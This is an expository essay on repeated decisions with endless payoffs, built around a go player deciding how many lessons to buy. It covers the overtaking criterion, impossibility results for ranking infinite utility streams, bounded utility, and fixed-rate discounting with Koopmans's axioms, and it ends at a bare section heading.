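# Endless Payoffs and One-Off Costs: Discounting and Flow-Rate Objectives in Repeated Decisions

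## The go player's problem and the terms it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the results depend partly on chance. Its standard rule is to choose the option whose payoffs have the largest sum on average. This rule fails when payoffs never end, because a small daily payoff and a large one both add up to infinity. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several substitutes. Some give later payoffs less weight, and others use the average payoff per unit of time. The choice among them matters a good deal when an agent can accept a one-time loss in return for a benefit that lasts forever.

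A small example of the difficulty comes from a comment thread on LessWrong (2010), a discussion forum about rationality. Kaj Sotala opened the thread that December with a question about careers in research, and one commenter imagined a man who plays the board game go in a coffee shop and plans to keep playing forever. Each win gives him 1 util, a unit of utility, and each loss takes 1 away. As soon as one game ends, the next begins. If he plays slowly, a game takes an hour and he wins 70% of his games. If he plays fast, a game takes 20 minutes and he wins 60%.

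A slow game earns him 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 utils on average, or 0.4 utils an hour. A fast game earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 utils on average, but he can play three in an hour, for 0.6 utils. After a thousand hours he can expect 400 utils from slow play and 600 from fast play. Over an endless future, the two totals are equally infinite.

The commenter then added a local professional who gives lessons. A week of lessons costs the player 50 utils and keeps him away from the coffee shop for that week, but it permanently "turns 1% of your losses into victories". The player must decide how many weeks of lessons to take, if any. One week seems clearly worthwhile because the cost is finite and the extra wins go on forever. The same reasoning applies to a second week, then a third, so the player never returns to playing. The commenter observed that counting utility per hour settles the choice between slow and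 fast play but not the question of lessons, and named discounting, which gives later utility less weight, as the usual solution.

### Utility, streams and plans

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent's expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities; the 0.2 utils for a fast game is an expected utility. Under expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers, gives this as an example of a normative theory, which describes what a perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power would choose. The go player is such an agent. He knows his odds exactly and makes no errors of calculation, so poor foresight does not cause his problem.

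Luck makes little difference either. In a week of non-stop fast games, he plays 504 and expects 100.8 utils, with a standard deviation of about 22. A bad week might bring him 60 utils and a good one 140, but over the years this variation becomes negligible relative to the total. The example also assumes that utilities from different times add up, and that his millionth win is worth as much to him as his first.

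Textbook problems in decision theory usually involve one choice. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, finding the way out of a maze or winning a game of chess takes a series of choices, each of which depends on the others. The go player faces an endless series of choices, and describing it requires two more terms.

A *plan* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every period and every situation. "Always play fast" is a plan, and so is "take ten weeks of lessons, then play fast forever". A *utility stream* is the endless sequence of utilities that an agent receives, one for each period. If each period is an hour, slow play gives the expected stream (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, …) and fast play gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, …). *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (2018) uses the same notation to discuss the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), the second of which is the first delayed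 by one period. Choosing a plan means choosing a stream, or a set of possible streams with a probability for each, and the difficulty is deciding when one stream is better than another.

### Why infinite totals give no answer

Some endless sums have a finite total. The running totals of 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … come as close to 2 as anyone likes without passing it, so mathematicians say that the sum converges to 2. The sum 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + … diverges, and calling its total infinite means only that its running total eventually passes every number. The sum for fast play also has an infinite total, even though its running total is always one and a half times as large. Comparing only the totals therefore can't distinguish the two sums. Subtracting one total from the other doesn't help, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

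*Infinity in ethics* (2001), Peter Vallentyne's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an even simpler version of the problem. An agent can produce two units of value at each time forever, or one unit at each time forever. Two units seem obviously better. But anyone who holds that overall value is the sum of the values at each time must either conclude that neither outcome is better or give up summation for such cases.

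The rule also gives the player no reason to avoid waste. Suppose he throws away 1,000 utils before his first game and gets nothing for them. This is a *one-off cost*, a loss of utility that falls within finitely many periods. His total is still infinite, so a comparison of totals doesn't count against the loss. For the same reason, it gives him no reason to take a lesson or to refuse one.

So the argument for lessons must rest on some other comparison. We can take the difference between the two streams in each week and add up these differences, which are one loss at the start and then a small gain every week forever. This sum also has no finite limit, but it grows in the lesson's favour.

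### What a lesson costs and what it returns

The commenter did not work the numbers out. The arithmetic below uses the figures in the example and adds three assumptions.

The player always plays fast, which earns more per hour at every level of skill. If lessons have cut his losses to a fraction q of their original number, fast play earns 3 − 2.4q utils an hour and slow play earns 1 − 0.6q, which is less for every q between 0 and 1. He plays all 168 hours of the week, as the example implies. Each lesson removes 1% of his remaining losses, so his chance of losing a game falls from 40% to 39.6% after the first lesson, to about 39.2% after the second, and to 0.4 × 0.99ⁿ after n lessons.

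A game is worth 1 util minus twice the chance of losing it, since a loss both forgoes the win and costs a util. With 504 games a week, the player's weekly earnings after n lessons are

504 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ) utils.

With no lessons this comes to 100.8 utils. In the week of his first lesson he loses 150.8 utils, which is the fee of 50 plus the 100.8 he would have won in the coffee shop. Afterwards he earns about 104.8 utils a week, a gain of 4.03, so he recovers this loss after about 37 weeks of play. His stream changes from (100.8, 100.8, 100.8, …) to (−50, 104.8, 104.8, …).

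The conclusion does not depend on the long hours. A man who played 40 hours a week would lose less by staying away, 74 utils in total, but he would also gain less, 0.96 utils a week, and would need about 77 weeks to recover the loss. Because the future is endless, recovering the loss in 77 weeks is as good as recovering it in 37.

Later lessons have longer payback times because fewer losses remain for them to prevent and a stronger player misses more wins during a week away from the board. After n lessons, the payback time for the next one is 137.4 / 0.99ⁿ − 100 weeks.

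| Lessons already taken | Weekly earnings (utils) | Full cost of the next lesson (utils) | Weekly gain from it (utils) | Weeks of play to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.8 | 150.8 | 4.03 | 37 |
| 10 | 139.4 | 189.4 | 3.65 | 52 |
| 50 | 260.1 | 310.1 | 2.44 | 127 |
| 100 | 356.4 | 406.4 | 1.48 | 275 |
| 200 | 450.0 | 500.0 | 0.54 | 926 |
| 300 | 484.2 | 534.2 | 0.20 | 2,702 |

The 301st lesson takes about 52 years of uninterrupted go to make up its full cost, so it would be a poor choice for a player with a normal lifespan. A player who plays forever still comes out ahead by taking it and every lesson after it, because the weekly gain from a lesson never falls to zero and the full cost never rises above 554 utils.

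### One lesson, or one more

The example contains two problems that are easy to confuse. One is whether to buy a single lesson, given that the player will then return to the coffee shop and stay there. The case for buying is strong, because he gives up 150.8 utils only once and is permanently ahead from the thirty-eighth week of play.

The other question is when to stop buying lessons. One more lesson would always leave him better off eventually, so no number is best. *Landesman Reviews Vallentyne* (Landesman, 1995) describes the general predicament, in which a person can choose freely among better and better alternatives and there may be no best one. An agent in that position can still do well by settling on some large number. But the go player decides week by week, and each time he compares a lesson with a return to the board, he chooses the lesson.

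If he follows that advice every time, his stream is (−50, −50, −50, …). A player who had never heard of the professional would earn 100.8 utils each week, so the student is 150.8 utils worse off every week. The weekly calculation is wrong because it includes income that he never collects. The first lesson was supposed to be worthwhile because 37 weeks of play would make up for it, but he spends those weeks on more lessons, each justified by weeks of play still further off.

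The *Infinity in ethics* entry describes a closely related problem. An agent can produce one unit of value now and stop, or wait for the chance to produce two, then three, and so on. An agent who always waits for the larger amount produces nothing. That agent loses nothing by waiting, whereas the go player loses 50 utils a week.

Taking lessons forever gives a total of minus infinity, while stopping after ten lessons, or ten thousand, gives plus infinity. Comparing totals therefore favors stopping at some point, but it can't determine when, because every stopping point has the same total.

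### What the paradox needs

Three features of the example produce this result, and the player has a definite answer if any one of them is missing.

The coffee shop never closes, but suppose it will shut after 520 weeks, about ten years. A lesson then makes sense only if enough weeks remain to repay it. The player does best to take 127 lessons in a row at the start and play for the remaining 393 weeks; another lesson would cost him slightly more than it returned. If the shop shuts after 1,040 weeks, the best number is 193. Every closing date has a best number of lessons, and that number rises without limit as the date moves further off. Without a closing date, the player has no final week from which to work out how many lessons to take.

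The gains also last. If a lesson's benefit wore off completely after 30 weeks, the first lesson would return about 121 utils but cost 150.8, so the player should decline it. He should also decline later lessons, which return less and cost more. The commenter's further variation, in which small strokes undo some of the player's skill and flashes of insight add to it, is relevant to whether the gains last.

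Finally, the professional never runs out of useful things to teach if each lesson turns 1% of the player's remaining losses into victories. The comment does not say whether it means this or 1% of the losses he began with. On the second reading, each lesson lowers his chance of losing by 0.4 percentage points and adds the same 4.03 utils a week. He would recover the cost of even the hundredth lesson, the most expensive, in about 136 weeks. He would then win every game and earn 504 utils a week, so a hundred-and-first lesson would cost him 554 utils and change nothing.

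## Comparing endless streams by their running totals

The go player's total earnings are infinite whether he takes one lesson or none, but both running totals are finite on any given date. Economists who wanted to compare endless futures without discounting later years built their methods on this fact. The oldest method measures every future against a fixed standard and adds up only the differences.

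### Ramsey's reference level

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation that lasts forever should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments, calling the practice "ethically indefensible", so total enjoyment over all time was infinite. To get around this, he assumed a highest rate of enjoyment that the nation can reach or at least approach, which he named Bliss. He then looked for the course that minimizes the nation's total shortfall from Bliss over all time.

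Suppose Bliss is 10 utils a week. One course gives 0, 0 and then 10 forever, and another gives 4, 4, 4 and then 10 forever. Both totals are infinite, but the shortfalls from Bliss add up to 20 for the first course and 18 for the second, so the second is better by 2 utils.

The go player's Bliss would be 504 utils a week, the amount he would earn by winning every game. Every plan's total shortfall from that level is infinite. If he stops taking lessons, he falls short by the same amount in every later week. If he never stops, he falls short by 554 utils in each of infinitely many lesson weeks. Ramsey's sum therefore can't distinguish good plans from bad ones here.

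Koopmans (1965), in *On the concept of optimal economic growth*, replaced Bliss with the golden rule path, on which consumption per worker stays at the highest level the economy can sustain. Koopmans took the utility that a path accumulates up to some date, subtracted what the golden rule path accumulates by then, and moved the date further off. The difference never exceeds a certain level, and it either approaches a limit or falls without bound. Paths with a limit are eligible, and the best path is the one with the highest limit.

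With a reference level of this kind, the go player can compare plans that contain the same number of lessons. If the reference is 104.8 utils a week, which is what he earns after one lesson, he ends up 154.8 utils below it by having the lesson in the first week and 158.9 below by playing first and having it in the second, so he should not put it off. But with no lessons he falls further behind the reference every week, and with two he eventually rises above it without limit. Koopmans could rely on an upper bound because no economy in the model can stay above the golden rule. The player has no such bound, because another lesson always raises his rate of earnings.

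### The overtaking criterion

The overtaking criterion, which von Weizsäcker introduced in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon* (1965), needs no reference level because it compares two streams directly. Stream x is better than stream y if there is a date T such that, at every later date t,

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ > y₁ + y₂ + … + yₜ.

In other words, from some date on, the running total of x is always higher. Landesman pictures Achilles and the tortoise running laps forever. Neither will ever finish, but if Achilles passes the tortoise and we know he will never fall behind again, we can still call him the winner.

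The first lesson passes this test. The student needs about 37 weeks of play to recover its cost, and so is still behind at the end of week 38 but ahead at the end of every later week. T is therefore 38. Waste also counts against a player under this criterion, since a player who throws away 1,000 utils before his first game stays 1,000 utils behind at every date.

*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) gives a stricter version, in which the lead must also stay above some fixed positive amount. The two versions give different results for the streams (1, 0, 0, 0, …) and (½, ¼, ⅛, …). The first is ahead at every date, but its lead shrinks toward zero because both streams add up to 1. Von Weizsäcker's formula ranks the first higher, which *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) describes as a type of impatience. Both versions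 give the same results in the lessons, where a lead never shrinks once established.

### Why no schedule of lessons is best

For any schedule that marks every future week as a lesson or as play, the player could have drawn up a better one.

If his schedule has only finitely many lessons, he can add another right after the last one. Every lesson eventually repays its cost, so the longer schedule's running total overtakes the shorter one's.

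He might instead go on taking lessons forever but leave time for play between them. If he takes lessons in weeks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, he needs only 19 in the first ten thousand years, yet he eventually becomes better than any fixed number of lessons could make him. This schedule overtakes every schedule with finitely many lessons. It is still not the best, because he could improve it by swapping a lesson with a week of play that comes immediately before it.

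Suppose he has already had n lessons when he reaches that week of play. On the old schedule, he plays first and then loses 50 utils in the lesson week. On the new one, he loses the 50 utils first and then plays with one more lesson, which earns him an extra 4.03 × 0.99ⁿ utils. The schedules are identical after these two weeks, so he keeps this lead forever. In the example, swapping weeks 3 and 4 gains him 3.95 utils.

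The only remaining schedule has a lesson every week. It yields −50 utils a week, and a week of play never yields less than 100.8, so any schedule with even one week of play is ahead of it from that week on. Endless lessons are therefore the worst schedule he could choose. Yet each swap improves the schedule by moving a lesson earlier, and a player who made every available swap would postpone play forever and be left with only lessons.

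The criterion can rank the schedules in this proof, but every schedule is worse than some other schedule, so none is best. Koopmans found the same problem in a model of economic growth. When the planner gives some weight to the size of a growing population, waiting longer to enjoy the benefits of an initial sacrifice always increases utility.

### Streams that the criterion leaves unranked

Some pairs of streams have no ranking. The running totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) are 1, 1, 2, 2, …, and those of (0, 1, 0, 1, …) are 0, 1, 1, 2, …. The first stream is ahead on odd dates and level on even ones, so there is no date after which either stream is always strictly ahead.

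In other cases, neither stream ever takes a permanent lead. For example, one stream might pay 1 util in each of periods 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31 and so on, with each block four times as long as the one before, while the other pays 1 util in each remaining period. The first stream's lead after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 periods is then 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11, and the swings keep growing.

Lessons can produce the same pattern. Suppose two students both start at the board. One takes a lesson and plays until he is well ahead. The other then takes two lessons and plays until he is well ahead, after which the first takes two more, and so on. Whoever has had more lessons gains on his rival every week, so he always regains the lead if he plays for long enough, and neither student overtakes the other for good.

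### Can a better rule fill the gaps?

The overtaking criterion is incomplete, meaning that it leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Economists have examined whether another rule could rank every pair while agreeing with the overtaking criterion wherever that criterion gives an answer. They ask for two properties, both of which the overtaking criterion satisfies. Equal treatment of dates means that rearranging the utilities of finitely many dates leaves a stream exactly as good. The Pareto principle means that a stream gets better when utility rises on some date and falls on none.

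Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that a complete and consistent ranking with both properties can't be continuous. Continuity here means that if a series of streams gets ever closer to some stream at all dates together, and every stream in the series is as good as a certain alternative, then so is the stream they approach. Suppose a stream pays 1 util on the first date, and every fraction from 0 to 1 turns up on some later date. Some of those later dates then pay 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0. If we move each amount one place along, the date with 0.99 gets 1, the date with 0.98 gets 0.99, and the first date gets the 0. This only rearranges 101 dates, so the new stream is exactly as good as the old one. But the new stream also differs by at most 0.01 on any date from the old stream with its first payoff cut from 1 to 0. With smaller steps, that difference becomes as small as we like. A continuous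 ranking would therefore have to rank the stream with the cut as high as the original, which violates the Pareto principle.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that, even without continuity, no formula can give every stream a real number so that better streams get higher numbers. The two properties create too many grades of goodness. One can construct a stream of 0s and 1s for every real number between 0 and 1. The stream for a larger number has all the 1s of the stream for a smaller number, plus infinitely many more. Adding a single 1 to any of these streams improves it but leaves it worse than the stream for any larger number. Each stream therefore needs its own gap on the number line, and every gap contains a fraction. One can number the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not the reals between 0 and 1, so the line doesn't have enough separate gaps.

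Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties exist. The proof uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many selections at once without any rule for making them. Zame showed that the weaker choice principle that suffices for nearly all of economics is not enough to prove that such a ranking exists, and that nobody can write down a formula and prove that it defines one.

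The argument starts with two streams whose utilities are drawn at random at every date. Rearranging finitely many dates does not change whether the first stream is better, so a theorem about such events implies that the probability of its being better is either 0 or 1. The second stream is equally likely to be better, and the two probabilities cannot both be 1, so both are 0 and the ranking must treat almost all pairs as equally good. But raising the utility at every date by tiny amounts can produce another typical stream, which is better by the Pareto principle. This contradiction can be avoided only if the ranking is so irregular that the probability is undefined, and no one can specify such a ranking explicitly.

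Zame also stated that every ranking with equal treatment, complete or not, leaves almost all pairs without a strict winner. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, by Greinecker and Nielsen, gives a counterexample to this preliminary theorem, though the main results still hold. The faulty step is valid for rules regular enough to have probabilities, including the overtaking criterion. The difference between the running totals of two random streams behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game and never stops changing sign. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because an agent choosing between plans rarely compares random streams.

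Lauwers reached a similar result for streams of only 0s and 1s. The proof takes any endless list of dates and builds two streams from it that pay out in alternate blocks, as in the example above. One can always reverse which stream is better by removing dates from the list. A complete ranking would therefore sort all endless lists of dates into two classes, with every list containing a sublist from the opposite class. Such a sorting, called a non-Ramsey set, requires the axiom of choice. Lauwers recalls Hermann Weyl's remark that such a proof announces a treasure without disclosing its location, and adds that nobody will ever disclose the location of this one.

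### The dispute among utilitarians

Philosophers came to the problem through utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that produces the most utility. Nelson (1991), in *Utilitarian Eschatology*, argued that anyone who applies the theory is committed to the surprising prediction that all pleasure and pain will one day end or dwindle away. Otherwise, total utility may be infinite whatever we do, in which case the theory gives us no way to distinguish right actions from wrong ones.

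Peter Vallentyne answered in 1993 with a principle that amounts to the overtaking criterion. Vallentyne (1994), in *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, acknowledged the economists' earlier work, which John Broome had pointed out to him. Garcia and Nelson (1994), in *The Problem of Endless Joy*, objected that the principle does not maximize anything a utilitarian cares about. Someone who reads two books a day forever reads faster than someone who reads one, but does not end up having read a greater number. Vallentyne suggested numbering the books. If the fast reader reads all of them and the slow reader only the even ones, the fast reader reads everything the slow one does and more. Landesman noticed that one can just as well give the fast reader the odd books and the slow reader all of them, so that the slow reader reads everything the fast one does and more.

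Landesman's advice was to stop defending a claim about "more" utility and to recommend actions that always keep ahead. That seems right for the go player, who doesn't need a view about the size of an infinite total to see that he is better off on every date after week 38.

Two further objections concern impartiality. Luc Van Liedekerke argued that a utilitarian should not care how utility is arranged in time, even when the rearrangement involves infinitely many dates. Yet the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) can be rearranged into (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …), which overtakes it. This is a real drawback, but no rival rule could avoid it while keeping the Pareto principle. Cain objected in *Infinite utility* (1995) that utilitarianism is about persons and should not add up utility date by date. This objection has no force when there is a single immortal player, since all the utility is his.

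Landesman objected that Vallentyne's principle does not help when no alternative is best, as when a buyer offers you any price below $1,000 for your used car. Landesman thought that a good solution to the problem of infinite totals should help there too.

### Ord's infinite numbers

Jordan Howard Sobel suggested in 1992 that utilitarians might use a number system with larger and smaller infinities, according to a note in Garcia and Nelson's paper. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) develops a theory of this kind using the hyperreal numbers, which add infinite and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary real numbers and keep the usual rules of arithmetic.

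In this system, an endless list of real numbers stands for a hyperreal number. The list 1, 2, 3, … stands for an infinite number written ω. Ord values a stream at the number its list of running totals stands for. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, so it is worth ω. The stream (2, 2, 2, …) is worth 2ω, and (0, 1, 1, …) is worth ω − 1. A one-off loss of 1 util lowers a stream's value by 1, and an extra util in every period raises it by ω.

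Applied to the go player, the method gives these values for a block of lessons followed by play forever.

| Lessons at the start | Value of the stream (utils) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100.8ω |
| 1 | 104.8ω − 154.8 |
| 10 | 139.4ω − 1,894 |
| 100 | 356.4ω − 40,642 |
| A lesson every week | −50ω |

The first lesson yields a net gain of about 4ω − 154.8, which makes it worth taking because ω is larger than any ordinary number. But no number of lessons is best under this method, because each further lesson raises the coefficient of ω and subtracts only a finite amount.

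Treating ω as a closing date gives a best number of lessons, but that number is infinite. A player whose coffee shop closes after 520 weeks should take 127 lessons, and for distant closing dates, doubling the number of weeks adds about 69 more. True statements of this kind about finite dates carry over to the hyperreals, so a shop that closed in week ω would also have a best number of lessons. A player who tried to take that many would spend every finite-numbered week with the professional, and his stream would be worth −50ω. Ord does not present the theory as a solution to paradoxes of infinite choice, which would need some other treatment.

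The theory also ranks no more streams than the overtaking criterion does, unless someone makes an arbitrary choice. To decide when two lists stand for the same number, mathematicians use an ultrafilter, which classifies every set of dates as large or small. If the odd dates are large, then (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is worth 1 util more than (0, 1, 0, 1, …); if the even dates are large, the two are equal. Ord shows that the overtaking criterion ranks exactly those pairs that are ranked the same way under every ultrafilter. Choosing a particular ultrafilter would rank the remaining pairs too, and Lauwers had already described complete rankings of running totals built in this way. But nobody can fully specify such an ultrafilter. Even if someone could, the resulting ranking would match the overtaking criterion on every added lesson and every swap, so the player would still have no best schedule.

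### Capping lifetime utility

Some decision theorists avoid infinite totals by putting an upper limit on utility. Suppose a life can be worth at most a million utils. If the player takes no lessons, he can expect to reach the limit after about 191 years of fast play, or 286 years of slow play. With 100 lessons first, he can expect to reach it after about 56 years. But he lives forever and earns a positive amount in an average week, so he is certain to reach the limit under each of these plans, and each is worth exactly a million utils.

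The cap rules out endless lessons, which never bring him to the limit. It also gives him a best result, which he had lacked. But it makes nearly all his plans equally good. He has no reason to prefer fast play to slow, to take the first lesson, or to avoid throwing away 1,000 utils. He also never has a reason to start playing this week, because one more lesson still leaves him sure of the full million. A limit that his life approaches gradually has the same effect, since every total that grows without end brings him all the way to it.

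He could break the ties by preferring to reach the limit sooner. About 280 lessons would then be best, and he would reach it in 46 years. But a higher cap would call for more lessons, just as a later closing date does, so the answer depends on a figure the example doesn't supply. The preference for reaching the limit sooner is also a separate assumption, because a cap on the total ignores dates. Ord instead objects that bounded utility changes choices in finite cases where nothing had gone wrong. A player who had already gained a million utils and had a century left to live would have no reason to win another game.

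## Discounting the future at a fixed rate

Discounting gives an endless stream a finite total by counting later utility for less. The agent has a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. He counts this period's utility in full, multiplies the next period's by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on, and adds the results. One util in every period is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which converges to 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, an endless stream of 1s is worth 10 utils and one of 2s is worth 20.

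Paul Samuelson proposed this formula in 1937 because it was simple and useful. *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (Callender 2022) points out that Samuelson did not think people ought to discount this way. The view that they should came later, from two sets of theorems described below.

### The purchase rule

Suppose an agent can pay a one-off cost c now and receive g extra utils in every period from the next one on. The gains are worth

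S = gγ + gγ² + gγ³ + …

Multiplying S by γ gives the same sum without its first term, so S − γS = gγ, and S = gγ/(1 − γ). The agent should therefore pay only if

c < gγ/(1 − γ).

An agent with discount factor γ should give up at most γ/(1 − γ) utils now to gain one extra util in every later period. This limit is 9 utils if γ is 0.9, 99 if γ is 0.99 and 999 if γ is 0.999. It grows without bound as γ approaches 1, and an agent who does not discount at all would give up any finite amount.

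### How many lessons to take

If the weight the go player gives to future utils falls by 5% a year, γ is about 0.999 a week, and one util a week forever is worth 1,013 utils to him now. The first lesson adds 4.03 utils a week, which is worth about 4,086 utils now. That is more than the lesson's full cost of 150.8 utils, so he should take it.

After n lessons, he should take another as long as

4.03 × 0.99ⁿ × γ/(1 − γ) > 50 + 504 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ).

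The left side is the discounted gain, and the right side is the fee plus a week's earnings from play. The inequality holds for the first 209 lessons and fails for the 210th, when the left side is 500 utils and the right side is about 505. So he studies for four years and then plays forever, earning 454.7 utils a week. Discounted to the start, this plan is worth about 366,000 utils. Playing without any lessons is worth 102,000, and taking lessons forever is worth −51,000.

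The same inequality determines when he should take each lesson. Moving a lesson one week earlier brings its cost forward and gives him one more week of the gain, which is an improvement exactly when the lesson is worth taking. With discounting, these swaps end once 209 lessons are at the start, whereas under the overtaking criterion they never ended.

| Yearly fall in weight | Value now of 1 util a week forever | Lessons | Years of study | Weekly earnings afterwards |
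|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,010 | 209 | 4.0 | 454.7 |
| 1% | 5,170 | 363 | 7.0 | 493.5 |
| 0.1% | 52,000 | 591 | 11.4 | 502.9 |
| 0.01% | 520,000 | 820 | 15.8 | 503.9 |

The best number of lessons grows with the logarithm of the player's patience. If v is the present value of 1 util a week forever, solving the inequality gives about 99.5 × ln((100 + v)/137.4) lessons. Each lesson reduces the gain from the next by 1%, so for a patient player v must be about 1% higher to justify one more, and a tenfold rise in v adds about 229 lessons. This growth is slow but has no limit, because v increases without bound as the discount rate approaches zero. So although every positive rate has a best number of lessons, no single number is best for all sufficiently low rates.

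A player whose weights fall by about 75% a year or more would refuse even the first lesson, so impatience alone doesn't settle whether to buy. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Comparative Patience*, proves that, for streams with finite totals, all impatient agents prefer one stream to another only if its running total never falls below the other's. A lesson always puts the player behind at first, so impatient players won't all prefer to buy it.

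### Koopmans's axioms

Why should an agent's preferences fit this formula? Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple conditions on preferences between endless streams imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired technical gaps in the original argument. Their version has the following axioms.

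- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two of the streams under consideration, and the comparisons are consistent: if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- **Sensitivity.** What happens in the first period can make a difference.
- **Independence.** How the agent trades off this period against the next does not depend on what comes later. If he would give up a good week now for a better one next week, he would do so whatever he expects to earn in ten years.
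- **Stationarity.** If two streams start with the same payoff, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which is better.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in payoffs do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. The axiom covers only streams that eventually become constant.
- **Constant equivalence.** For every stream, some steady payoff is exactly as good.
- **Tail robustness.** If a stream is better than a steady payoff, it remains better when the agent switches to that steady payoff at any sufficiently late date. The same holds for streams that are worse.

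Bleichrodt and colleagues proved that an agent satisfies all seven exactly when some discount factor between 0 and 1 and some continuous, nonconstant utility function together reproduce his preferences.

Independence and stationarity already imply that the weight of utility changes by the same factor γ from each period to the next, and part of the proof shows why γ must be less than 1. Let R be the value of receiving a payoff forever, and u the utility of receiving it once. Receiving it forever means receiving it now and then forever from the next period on, so R = u + γR. If γ were 1, u would have to be 0 for every payoff, and nothing would matter to the agent. If γ were greater than 1, R would equal u/(1 − γ), which gets smaller as u gets larger. Such an agent would prefer cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake forever, which tail robustness rules out.

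The overtaking criterion satisfies sensitivity, independence and stationarity without any discounting, so one of the other axioms must explain the difference. Under this criterion, the stream from a single lesson, (−50, 104.8, 104.8, …), is worse than a steady 104.8 utils a week but better than any smaller steady payoff. No steady payoff is exactly as good, which violates constant equivalence, and the jump at 104.8 violates continuity. A player who discounts at 5% a year values the stream the same as a steady 104.68. Constant equivalence and continuity in effect require an exchange rate between one-off costs and permanent flows, so an agent who accepts them must reject the idea that any permanent gain outweighs any finite cost.

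This matters for a moral argument that some people draw from the axioms. According to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a planner who does not discount must violate sensitivity, because an infinite future overwhelms the losses of any one generation, and could justify starving the first generation for a tiny improvement that lasts forever. The claim about starvation is correct, but the claim about sensitivity is too strong. Under the overtaking criterion, a loss in the first period always makes a stream worse when nothing else changes, although any permanent gain, however small, can outweigh it.

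### Why the rate must be constant

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if an agent weights utility by its distance from the present, only a constant discount rate ensures that he will still want to follow his original plan whenever he reconsiders it.

Suppose the agent gives utility after a delay of d periods the weight λ(d). When he compares two dates that are d and d + 1 periods away, he trades one against the other using the ratio λ(d + 1)/λ(d). One period later, the same two dates are d − 1 and d periods away, and the ratio is λ(d)/λ(d − 1). For him never to change his mind, these ratios must be equal for every d. If γ is the common ratio, then λ(d) = γᵈ.

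Callender illustrates the alternative with a homeowner who hates cleaning gutters and gives an event d days away the weight 1/(1 + d). This is a form of *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the discount rate falls as the delay gets longer. Cleaning the gutters today seems twice as bad to the homeowner as cleaning them tomorrow. If the cleaning is already a year away, putting it off one more day makes it seem only about 0.3% less bad.

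Suppose the job will cost this homeowner 10 utils on day 365 or 15 utils on day 366, after the leaves have fallen. Today, the earlier date looks better, because 10/366 is less than 15/367. On day 365, the homeowner must choose between losing 10 utils at once and losing 15 the next day, which counts as 7.5, and so puts the job off. A cleaning company could in principle make money from such reversals, but Callender notes that people still dispute whether changing one's mind in this way is irrational.

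These weights would not help the go player anyway. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite limit, so a permanent gain would again be worth any finite cost.

As an exception to Strotz's result, a discount rate can vary without causing reversals if it depends on the calendar date. Rasmusen, whom Callender cites, observed that someone may discount at 5% during the 2030s and 10% during the 2040s, as long as each decade keeps its rate as it approaches. Reversals come from rates that vary with the delay from the present, because that delay shrinks as time passes.

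With a constant discount rate, the go player keeps to his plan. After 100 lessons he still wants 109 more, and after 209 he wants to play. In every later week he finds that another lesson isn't worth taking.

### When gains grow faster than weights shrink

A discount factor below 1 makes the total finite if payoffs stay within fixed limits, as the go player's do. It may fail if they keep growing. Suppose the gain from a purchase is g next period and then grows by a factor G each period. Its discounted value is

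gγ + gGγ² + gG²γ³ + … = gγ/(1 − γG),

but only if γG is less than 1. Otherwise the terms never shrink, and the sum is infinite.

Suppose the coffee shop raises its stakes, so that each win and loss matters 6% more every year. For a player whose weights fall by 5% a year, γG is 0.95 × 1.06 = 1.007. All his plans that end in endless play are again worth plus infinity, and finite costs no longer affect their value. If the stakes rose by only 5% a year, γG would be 0.9975 and every total would be finite. He could restore finite totals in the first case by discounting more steeply, but faster growth would make them infinite again. If the stakes doubled each period, this would happen for any γ of ½ or more.

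The discount rate needs to exceed the growth rate of utility, which can be lower than that of money or consumption. If utility is the square root of consumption, 6% growth in consumption means about 3% growth in utility, and a discount of 5% is enough. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that, for an economy with steady growth, tail robustness amounts to requiring that discounting outpace the growth of utility. They also found that Koopmans's original axioms implicitly require utility to have an upper limit, because Koopmans applied them to every conceivable stream. Without that limit, a stream could provide more than 1/γ utils in the second period, more than 1/γ² in the third, and so on, and its discounted total would be infinite.

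A growing population raises the same difficulty. In the 1965 growth model, Koopmans could avoid discounting by comparing welfare per head. But if each period's welfare is weighted by the number of people alive, the planner has to discount to offset the growing weights. Koopmans saw no way to give equal weight to everyone who will ever live in a population that grows forever.

### Postponing a good purchase forever

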